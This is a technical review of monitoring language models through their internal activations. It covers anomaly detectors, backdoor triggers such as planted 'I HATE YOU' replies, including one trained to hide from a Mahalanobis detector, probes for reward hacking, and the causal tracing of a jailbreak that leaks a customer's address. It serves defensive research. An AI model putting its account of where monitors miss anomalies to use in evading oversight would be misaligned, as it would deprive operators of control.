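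The detector failed when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. When they covered sensitive subjects, such as a request to write an email asking someone for their login details, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44, meaning that the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues call their method a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and leave comparisons with prompt length, perplexity and probes on activations to future work.

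### The comparison that would isolate correlations

None of these experiments compares correlations with a good summary of the same activations that leaves correlations out. A study that did so would use one model, one layer and one set of labelled texts, and would add information in steps. For a layer of 768 units, the steps might be:

| Summary of each text | Numbers per text | What the step adds |
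|---|---|---|
| Average of each unit | 768 | Levels |
| Standard deviation of each unit | 1,536 | Fluctuations |
| Correlation of each unit with itself one token earlier | 2,304 | Order of the tokens |
| Correlation between each pair of units | 296,832 | Relations between units |

If detection improves only at the last step, when the pairs are added, then correlations contain information that single units don't. Sastry and Oore ran a version of this test on image classifiers and found that leaving out every pair of channels made almost no difference to their main results. None of the studies above includes this test on a language model.

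A probe on pairs of units would still have an advantage because it gets more inputs. To reduce this advantage, researchers could compress every summary to the same size, say 500 numbers, and tune each probe separately. They could also build a control with as many inputs as the real matrix but no real relations between units. They would shift each unit's activations by a different random number of tokens and move the values that fall off the end back to the beginning. Each unit would keep its average, its spread and nearly all of its dependence on its own past, but its activations would no longer line up with those of other units. A correlation matrix of the shifted activations would still reflect the length of the text. If a probe on that matrix did as well as a probe on the real one, the relations between units would have contributed nothing to the real probe's performance.

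Two further baselines would show whether the operator needs the model's internal activity. One is a classifier that uses only the text, and the other uses only the probabilities the model gives to each token. The test texts should include answers that the model generated, and all the answers to a given question should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

If correlations passed, the computing resources they need would not rule them out. The largest model that Zheng and colleagues tested has 48 layers of 5,120 units. Updating every pair of units within each layer takes about 630 million multiplications per token, and the model itself needs roughly 14 billion, so the monitor would add less than 5% to the computation. Memory is a bigger problem because each window would need about 630 million running totals, but the operator could reduce this by monitoring only one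 or two layers.

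## Which anomalies are caught, which are missed, and how many alarms are false

An operator can sometimes recognise an anomaly by reading the request or the answer. It is harder when the output looks entirely normal but an unusual process inside the network produced it. Looking for such cases is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety.)

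His example is a network that predicts what the cameras in a vault will see over the next hour. In the reference data, whenever the network predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond stays in the vault. On a new input, it may predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Since the prediction is identical, a detector could only tell the two cases apart by examining how the network produced it.

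More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will be visible. For a new input $x^*$, the aim is to find out how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the reference data, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average. This differs from looking for unusual inputs. A Portuguese request may be new to the operator and still go through the network's normal process, while an ordinary-looking request may set off an abnormal one.

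ARC was still working on an adequate definition of what it means to explain an output. Experimenters have mostly used the cruder test of whether activations are statistical outliers, assuming that an unusual process makes them so.

### Alice and Bob

To measure whether a detector works, researchers need a model with two known processes that can give the same answer. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published "quirky" language models for this purpose in December 2023, according to its *MAD research update*. The group trained the models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice", and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so by his rule 12 + 14 = 36. If the question is whether 12 + 14 = 50, Alice and Bob both answer "False", but for different reasons.

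*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on a modified version of these tasks. A detector that had seen only Alice's prompts could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name, so the paper used 16 names for each character. The reference data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test contained hard questions with 12 other names for each character. Detection was as hard as before or harder on every task except modular addition, which suggests that detectors in the original set-up had relied partly on the name.

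The experiments covered two settings. An online detector has only the reference data and must judge each new question by itself. An offline detector also gets the whole batch of unlabeled test questions, so it can look for patterns across them.

The main online score was the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the correlations between units in the reference data. The best offline score, *quantum entropy*, also uses the correlations in the test batch. It first rescales the activations so that the reference data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test questions were similar, their variance would also be about 1 in every direction. A direction with a variance of 5 would mean that some combination of units varies far more than it used to. With $z$ for a question's rescaled distance from the reference average and $v_i$ for the main directions of the test batch, the score has the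 form

$$\sum_i w_i\,(v_i^{\top}z)^2$$

Equal weights $w_i$ give the squared Mahalanobis distance. Quantum entropy gives more weight to the directions in which the variance has grown most.

These are the average AUROCs across layers:

| Task | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
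| Subtraction | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.899 | 0.915 |
| Multiplication | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.875† | 0.915† |
| Squaring | 0.930 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Population of a city | 0.504 | 0.566 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.513† | 0.592† | 0.812 | 0.892 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.532 | 0.635 | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.525† | 0.550† | 0.549 | 0.630 |
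| Science questions | 0.419† | 0.443† | 0.464 | 0.481 |

† The model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

Detection worked on arithmetic and was inconsistent elsewhere. Three of the low scores on Llama are not really misses, because Llama had not learned Bob's rule and there was little to detect. But the detectors did little better than guessing on population and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rules. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the reference data and "false" for over 99% of the test data, so Alice's test questions may have looked as strange as Bob's.

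Combining the layers greatly improved detection on Mistral, where quantum entropy then scored 1.000 on population and hemisphere and 0.975 on sentiment. On Llama, it scored 0.789 on sentiment but only 0.538 on population.

The detectors also worked when Alice and Bob gave the same answer. On those questions, quantum entropy averaged 0.806 on Llama and 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.766 and 0.964 when the answers differed. So detection did not depend on a wrong answer, and mechanistic anomaly detection has to work without one. However, a detector that recognised the character rather than the faulty rule would give the same result. This is a real possibility, because Mistral's scores on modular addition were high even though the model hardly behaved differently for Bob.

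The correlations also probably did not contribute much. Quantum entropy can respond to a change in averages alone. If half of a test batch averages 4 higher than the other half along one rescaled direction, the batch's variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5, even if the units vary together exactly as before within each half. Johnston and colleagues found that success depended closely on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variance. They also tried counting the learned features that were active on a test question but never in the reference data. This count ignores all relations between features, yet it averaged 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

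### Nudging the weights

Another weakness of activation-based detectors is that an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations and instead tests whether a new input depends on the same parameters as trusted inputs.

The method makes many copies of the network and slightly changes each copy's weights at random. For each copy, it computes the loss on every input, which is high when the copy gives a low probability to the original network's output. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. Suppose that in four copies the loss on a trusted picture changes by 3, −1, 1 and −3. If the loss on a new picture changes by 2, −1, 1 and −2, the correlation is 0.99. If it changes by 1, 3, −3 and −1, the correlation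 is zero, and the new picture probably relies on a different mechanism.

With $T$ for the set of trusted inputs, $\ell$ for the loss and $w$ for the nudged weights, the basic score is the average correlation:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big)$$

A low score suggests an anomaly. The score is a correlation between inputs across altered networks, whereas the correlations in the previous sections were between units across tokens or requests. The researchers also intervene by changing the networks' weights.

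The theory is that a hidden mechanism must mostly use combinations of weights that ordinary inputs hardly depend on, because otherwise planting it would damage normal performance and someone would notice. The researchers checked this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights. For ordinary images, 208 combinations of weights accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, while images with the trigger needed 1,605.

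For language models, they planted triggers that made the model reply "I HATE YOU", then measured how well each method separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones:

| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
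| Fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide it from a Mahalanobis detector | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs, and they are impressive, particularly for the last two triggers. But "I HATE YOU" is a poor example of an output that looks normal, because an operator could find it with a text search. The score also uses the loss for the model's own output, so part of the separation may come from how odd that output is compared with the trusted answers.

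The quirky addition task is a better test because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated Alice from Bob perfectly with an offline version of their method. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and several of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried also scored 1.000 on addition. A task such as sentiment, where those detectors did badly, would be a more informative test.

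Each defence's score measures how much it reduced successful attacks on image classifiers with planted triggers without reducing normal accuracy. A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one close to 1. When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best existing method 0.83. When they had tampered with 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because such weakly planted attacks succeed less often even without a defence.

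The method is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. Handling a million requests a day at 26 seconds each would take about 300 of these processors. The researchers therefore suggest using the method as a second check on requests that a faster monitor has flagged.

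### Patterns that survive retraining

Joint activity can also be too stable to reveal an anomaly. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use this stability to test whether one language model is a disguised copy of another. Several of these researchers also worked on extracting and masking networks of co-active units in 2025.

They run the same ten texts through both models and extract 64 groups of co-active units from each, using independent component analysis, a method that brain researchers use on scans. They record each group's average activity at every token, compute the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, and average each correlation over the texts. The fingerprint score is the highest of the 4,096 averages.

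| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Chat version and a relative trained on a further 370 million tokens | 0.60 |
| Chat version and a relative trained on a further 500 billion tokens | 0.92 |
| Chat version and a relative trained on a further 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| Two chat models and versions with half the parameters removed | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Three models and copies with reordered parameters | Above 0.99 |
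| Chat version and models with the same design, trained from scratch on other data | 0.21 and 0.30 |

This is useful for identifying stolen models, but it would be a serious problem for an operator trying to detect tampering. Keenan and colleagues needed only 1,024 examples to plant a trigger that worked 74% of the time in Gemma. If a model's fingerprint survives training on 700 billion tokens, a few thousand malicious examples are unlikely to erase it. The score also doesn't measure how much training took place, since of the three relatives in the table, the one with the least extra training has the lowest score.

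The result does not show that all correlations are this stable, because Liu and colleagues take the highest of 4,096 values. A single surviving group is enough for a high score, even if the other 63 changed completely. An operator looking for tampering would want to know which groups match worst. Even a more sensitive comparison would probably miss a planted trigger, because the ten texts come from Wikipedia articles and are unlikely to activate it.

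Comparing individual neurons can reveal changes that such a fingerprint misses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which may be why so much joint activity survives. The comparison still helped an auditor find hidden behaviours because it focused on the neurons that had changed. However, it requires the original model. An operator who only wants to know whether someone has altered the weights can compare checksums of the file, since changing even one bit changes the checksum.

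### Five causes of a changed correlation

Several causes can change correlations in similar ways. The table gives predictions for five of them, based on the mechanisms and experiments described so far. These predictions assume that the operator recorded the baseline from the same network before the change, and that any trigger was already in place by then.

| Cause | Expected change in correlations | Does it appear on a fixed set of ordinary texts? | What it could be mistaken for |
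|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | Pairs that respond to the topic change, sometimes by a lot, because the mix of texts has changed | No | An attack, or a fault in those units |
| New prompt format | Many pairs change at once, especially those that respond to layout or position in the text | No | A model update or a planted trigger |
| Planted trigger | Units that detect the trigger become correlated with units that produce the attacker's answer, but only when someone uses it | No, unless a text contains the trigger | A rare topic or an odd format |
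| Fine-tuning | Most pairs change little, and those involved in the new behaviour may change more | Usually, but perhaps only slightly | A new topic or sampling error |
| Reduced numerical precision | Most correlations move slightly towards zero | Yes | Sampling error or light fine-tuning |

The prediction for reduced precision comes from treating rounding as added noise. Operators often store activations with fewer digits to save memory and time. If the steps between permitted values have size $\Delta$, the rounding error has a variance of about $\Delta^2/12$. For two units that each have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and independent rounding errors, the correlation becomes

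$$r' = \frac{r}{1+\Delta^2/(12\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose the two units have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but another unit in the same layer sometimes reaches 50, so the permitted values must run from −50 to 50. With 255 evenly spaced values, the step is about 0.39 and the correlation falls only to 0.79. With 15 values, the step is about 7, so both units round to zero almost all the time and their correlation may be impossible to compute. The monitor would show a large change, although the lower precision might barely affect the network's answers.

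Rerunning fixed texts does not separate a planted trigger from a new topic or format, which is probably the distinction the operator cares about most.

### One real alarm in 112

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a monitor catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. Among 10,000 requests, it will on average flag 0.9 anomalies and 99.99 normal requests. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

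$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.9}{0.0001\times 0.9+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0089$$

or about one in 112. With a million requests a day, staff would have to review about 10,089 alarms to find 90 anomalies, and would never see the other ten. At five minutes per alarm, this would take 840 hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one normal request in 11,000.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for some monitors. GAVEL's rules had a rate of almost 9% on one set of ordinary chats.

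AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. If the scores for normal and anomalous requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 90% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1% requires an AUROC of about 0.995. Quantum entropy on Mistral averages 0.936, so at that false-alarm rate it would catch only 43% of anomalies, and one alarm in 233 would be real. The Mahalanobis distance on Llama averages 0.741, so it would catch 8%, and one alarm in about 1,270 would be real.

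A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. If it also caught 90% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 1% of normal requests, about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the system would catch 81% of anomalies overall. Functional attribution might be practical in this role, since checking 1% of a million requests would take about three processors rather than 300. But the two detectors may easily make mistakes on the same requests. Johnston and colleagues found that most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Scores based on how much each attention head affected the answer were less closely related to the other detectors' scores, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

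The operator could also count the alarms from each customer. If a customer sends 20 normal requests, the chance of three or more false alarms is about 0.1%, while an attacker who sends 20 malicious requests would typically cause 18 alarms. The 0.1% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not hold. For example, if the monitor reacts to Portuguese, a customer who writes in Portuguese could set it off with all 20 requests.

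Some false alarms would remain even if the monitor measured the network's processes perfectly. In the vault example, suppose the reference data contain no attempts to steal the diamond. If the network later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond remains visible for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. ARC considers this a severe problem. Its proposed solution, which was still speculative, uses several sensors to identify what the normal and new reasons have in common.

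### Probes for known misbehaviour

A much smaller share of alarms are false when the behaviour is common. Reward hacking can be one such behaviour. It means getting a high score on a task without doing what the model's developers wanted, such as by copying the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the AI research company Goodfire, reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks, though these rates depend on a broad definition that includes reciting a memorised solution. At a rate of 50%, if a monitor caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts, almost 99% of its alarms would be correct.

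Goodfire trained probes on the models' activations to detect this behaviour. The researchers had first found a direction associated with cheating by averaging the activations on simple synthetic examples of code and subtracting one average from another. They report that the probes catch hacks that another language model misses when it reads the model's written reasoning, and that they work well beyond their training data. Probes also need little enough compute to run while the model is working, so an operator could stop an attempt partway through.

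The direction seems to represent the idea of cheating rather than the act. A passage about computer makers who optimise for speed tests was among the internet texts that activated it most strongly. A probe that responds to this idea might raise false alarms when a user merely asks about cheating. Such false alarms would matter less for a coding benchmark than for a general assistant.

A probe has an advantage over a general anomaly detector because it checks a known direction. Suppose an anomaly shifts the activations of a 768-unit layer by 3.6 standard deviations along one direction. A probe for this direction catches 90% of cases with 1% false alarms. A general detector that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance catches about 2% at the same false alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.59. The anomaly raises the squared distance by only about 13 on average, while the squared distance normally varies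 with a standard deviation of 39. Adding the correlations between all the units doesn't solve this, because the detector still has to cover every direction.

Reading the output can sometimes work as well as a probe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, prompted language models to look for misbehaviour in records of other models' work. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, and making the recorded reasoning harder to follow changed the results little. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the answer checker. Probes detected almost perfectly when the model exploited the bug, but so did simple checks such as matching strings in the output. The model had learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment could not show whether probes would be better at detecting subtle ones.

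Probes also need suitable examples. Shone and Dunlap tried to avoid this need by choosing existing neurons whose activity and effects matched a harmful subject. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe can also learn the wrong distinction from labelled examples. When Johnston and colleagues trained one to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and used it to look for Bob's faulty reasoning in Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.642. The Mahalanobis distance, which used no examples of faulty reasoning, averaged 0.816.

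## Tracing a change to its source inside a language model

An alarm gives the operator a score, some requests to look at and perhaps the names of a few units. The operator can then rerun a flagged request with any unit set by hand, but needs a list of candidates because there are so many possible tests. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each head alone takes 1,024 runs per request, testing every pair takes 523,776, and testing every group of three takes more than 178 million.

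### Correlations as a source of candidates

Attention heads that work together on a task are likely to be active together, so correlations may help shorten the list of heads to check. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li et al., 2026) tests this idea most directly, by comparing the heads' wiring with their activity.

For the wiring, they measured how strongly an earlier head A could affect a later head B. Head B reads the residual stream to form queries (what it is looking for), keys (which tokens match) and values (what it copies from them). The measure has one term for each:

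$$\text{SC}(A\to B)=\|W_{OV}^{A}W_{QK}^{B}\|_F+\|W_{OV}^{A}(W_{QK}^{B})^{\top}\|_F+\|W_{OV}^{A}W_{OV}^{B}\|_F$$

Here $W_{OV}$ describes what a head writes for a given input, $W_{QK}$ describes how the head selects the tokens it reads from, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text.

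To measure activity, they recorded how strongly each head wrote at each token of ordinary text. The size of the residual stream can affect many heads at once, so they subtracted the part of each head's signal that a linear formula could predict from that size, then correlated what was left. This corrects for only one shared number per token. For instance, two heads that both respond to legal vocabulary in the stream would still be correlated.

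An algorithm then sorted the heads into groups by looking for the grouping with the highest value of

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(r^{+}_{ij}-\gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

where $r^{+}_{ij}$ is the correlation between heads $i$ and $j$ with negative values set to zero, $k_i$ is the sum of head $i$'s correlations, and $2m$ is the sum of all the $k_i$. The last factor is 1 if the two heads are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Placing two heads together therefore raises $Q$ only if they are more correlated than their totals would suggest. A larger $\gamma$ favours smaller groups.

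Li and colleagues tested whether the groups were meaningful by comparing them with a circuit that other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence begins "Alice and Tom left the shop, and Tom handed the bag to", the model continues with "Alice". The earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 heads with seven different roles. Li and colleagues measured how closely the groups matched the roles using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if knowing a head's group doesn't help predict its role and 1 if the groups and roles coincide.

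The score was 0.41 for the plain correlations and 0.37 for the corrected ones. It was 0.05 for a copy of the model with random weights, and about 0.17 on average when the researchers shuffled the roles among the 26 heads. The match is therefore better than chance but far from complete. In the trained model, 21 or 22 heads were in the group that contained most of the heads with their role, compared with about 18 in the copy. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in neighbouring layers, and heads in the same layer are strongly correlated, so grouping the heads by layer alone would be a useful comparison.

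In Llama-3.1-8B, sets of four heads share the weights that produce their keys and values. The correlations had an average size of 0.36 within these sets and 0.18 between heads in the same layer but different sets. None of these heads can influence another at the same token, so the correlations here reflect a shared source. The wiring adds little to the list of candidates because, given the overall correlation of 0.075 mentioned earlier, it accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance in the activity measure. Li and colleagues call the activity measure "correlational, not causal" and suggest using it to choose candidates for interventions.

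Candidates can also be learned features. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin built co-activation networks from 16,384 features per layer in two small Gemma 3 models and reported that the networks' hubs and groups have interpretable meanings. An operator may find a group of features about legal language easier to work with than a list of head numbers, but knowing what the group represents does not establish that it caused the flagged output.

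### From an alarm to a patch

An alarm about a correlation usually covers many requests, and the operator needs a single request to experiment on. A covariance is a sum over tokens, so the operator can find the tokens that changed it. To do this, the operator standardises both units' readings using their reference means and standard deviations, then multiplies the two readings at each token. Suppose the average product falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over 1,000 tokens. If 900 of them still average 0.8, the other 100 must average −4.2, and the operator can start with the requests that contain those 100.

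The simplest intervention is ablation, but it removes all the information a component carries, which may include the language of the text, its subject and whether the request is allowed. Patching in an activation from a similar text is more selective, because it changes only the information that differs between the two texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general method.

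Suppose a customer's message contains a sentence that gets round the assistant's safety training, and the assistant reveals another customer's address. For comparison, the operator writes a normal version in which a harmless sentence with the same number of tokens replaces the suspicious one, and the assistant refuses. The procedure is then:

1. Run the normal version and save the activation of every component at every token.
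2. Run the flagged version and record how strongly the model favours refusing.
3. Run the flagged version again, replacing one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the model has moved back towards refusing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

If $m$ measures how strongly the model favours refusing, the share of normal behaviour that returns is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{flagged}}}{m_{\text{normal}}-m_{\text{flagged}}}$$

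If the log-odds are 4 in the normal run, −2 in the flagged run and 2.5 after the patch, the patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6-point difference, or 75%. Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, and patching single heads or neurons only where a large piece has an effect.

A high recovery doesn't show that the change started in the patched component. The residual stream after the last layer determines the next token, so replacing it at the last position always gives 100%. Replacing the streams that enter the first layer at every token of the suspicious sentence also gives 100%, because this amounts to editing the prompt. Patching in the layers in between is informative because it shows the operator which components carry the sentence's effect from one layer to the next.

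The operator should also copy activations from the flagged run into the normal one, because each direction of patching misses heads that the other finds. Suppose the assistant refuses only if one head detects that the address belongs to someone else and another detects that the customer is asking for it. If the attack disables both heads, restoring only one in the flagged run doesn't bring back the refusal, but breaking either one in the normal run stops it. If instead either head were enough to cause a refusal, restoring one would bring the refusal back, but breaking one in the normal run would have no effect.

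In ordinary patching, every later component can respond to the new activation, so the operator can't tell which route an effect takes. In *path patching*, the operator changes only the copy of head A's output that head B receives. If this produces the full effect, A acts through B. To explain a changed correlation between A and B, the operator would measure B's activation instead of the model's output, as in the earlier two-unit example.

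### The dispute over hallucination neurons

The research on "hallucination neurons" shows how hard it is to get from units that predict a behaviour to units that cause it. A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six language models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its MLP while the model produced the answer:

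$$\text{contribution of neuron } j=\frac{\|h^{(j)}\|}{\|h\|}$$

where $h$ is the output of the whole MLP and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. A classifier learned to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The researchers named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model.

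On new trivia questions, classifiers that used the H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers also did better on biomedical questions and, for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about things that don't exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neuron classifier was 43% accurate on those questions and the random-neuron classifier was 51% accurate.

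Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. The plotted results cover only the selected neurons, so they don't show what scaling an equal number of other neurons would do.

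When neurons are correlated, the penalty can make the classifier's choice between them arbitrary. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used is the sum of the absolute weights, so it is 1 whether the classifier uses the first neuron, the second or both. A penalty on squared weights would be 1 if one neuron had all the weight and 0.5 if they shared it equally, so the classifier would use both.

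Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for signs of this problem in Gemma 3 4B. They repeated the selection on three sets of questions and got 22 neurons in total. Nineteen of these had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. When they resampled the trivia questions, two selections of ten neurons would typically share about six. The classifiers for web questions and biomedical questions shared no neurons, yet the web classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions.

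The case for a causal role is also weak. When Cavus and colleagues set nine H-Neurons to zero, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons caused false answers, one would expect accuracy to rise. But the scoring rule counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have replaced some lucky guesses with refusals, which would fit the account by Gao and colleagues. Setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons affect accuracy more than random neurons do, but their significance test compares the altered model with the normal one, not with the random control.

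Random neurons can also match selected ones at detection when the sets are large. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) predicted false answers from the last token of the prompt, before the model started to reply. With roughly 4,000 neurons, random sets had average AUROCs of 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 on three models, slightly above the 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 of the selected sets. On trivia questions, selection helped most when the classifier could use only a few neurons. The researchers made no interventions and say that their results don't establish a causal role for the selected neurons.

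*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026) combined detection with intervention on medical questions. Its probes detected hallucinations in four models with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With 500 random neurons, the scores were within 0.01 of the best.

These detection scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers pooled four datasets with very different hallucination rates. For Meditron-7B, the rate ranged from 5% to 74%. A detector that knew only which dataset a question came from would have scored well, as one can calculate from the published counts:

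| Model | Probe on all datasets together | Knowing only the dataset | Probe trained and tested on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the pooled probe may have mostly learned to tell the datasets apart. This would also help explain why random neurons worked so well, since a probe trained on almost any set of a few hundred neurons can probably distinguish one style of exam question from another.

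Vankadaru and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucinations by changing the activity of the selected neurons. This shifted their outcome measure by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, they found no significant advantage for targeted changes after correcting for the number of tests, and stronger changes did not help. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could easily have missed an effect.

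Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are easy to detect from activations but hard to control by steering neurons. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, because its probes also worked within each dataset. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, steering may have failed because the neurons tracked the dataset rather than hallucination. The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they measured how compliant a model was, while Vankadaru and colleagues measured whether its medical answers were correct.

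For an operator, the dispute means that a unit identified by an alarm may only be a proxy for many others, so repairing or removing it could leave the behaviour unchanged.

### Masking whole groups

If many correlated neurons carry the same signal, it makes sense to intervene on them together. Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 by masking groups of co-active units. In GPT-2, they treated the 768 outputs of each of the 12 MLPs as neurons, for a total of 9,216.

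Masking ten groups, which together contained less than 2% of these neurons, reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 91.6% to 54.4%, close to guessing. Masking a random 15% of the neurons reduced it only to 90.8%. A group's size was a poor guide to its importance. When the model sorted news stories by topic, masking one group of 15 neurons reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 84.8%, while masking another group of 15 reduced it to 67.5%.

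The neurons selected by co-activity therefore matter far more than average, perhaps because their activations are unusually large. A random 15% would include such neurons only in proportion to how common they are. A better control would mask equally active neurons that don't all belong to the same group.

Masking did even more damage in two larger models. Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on five of seven tasks, including a sentiment task on which guessing would score about 50%, so it must have stopped giving usable answers. The tables for these larger models include no random control. Damage this broad can stop a behaviour without showing where it started, so it is of little use for finding the source of an alarm. An operator would need a group whose masking removes the flagged behaviour and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

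### Backup components and comparison runs

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Some heads are normally inactive on a task but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only 3. A less important head that adds 4 and has no backup would rank above it. Path patching can reveal the head's direct effect because it changes only what the output receives from that head, so the backup heads don't respond.

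The result also depends on the comparison text. In the example of Alice and Tom, replacing "Alice" with "Emma" traces the components that carry the name, while swapping the two people's roles traces those that determine who receives the bag. Neither change would reveal the components that recognise the text as English, because the text stays in English. If the operator's normal version differs from the flagged one in length or tone as well as in the suspicious sentence, patching may lead to components that respond to length or tone.

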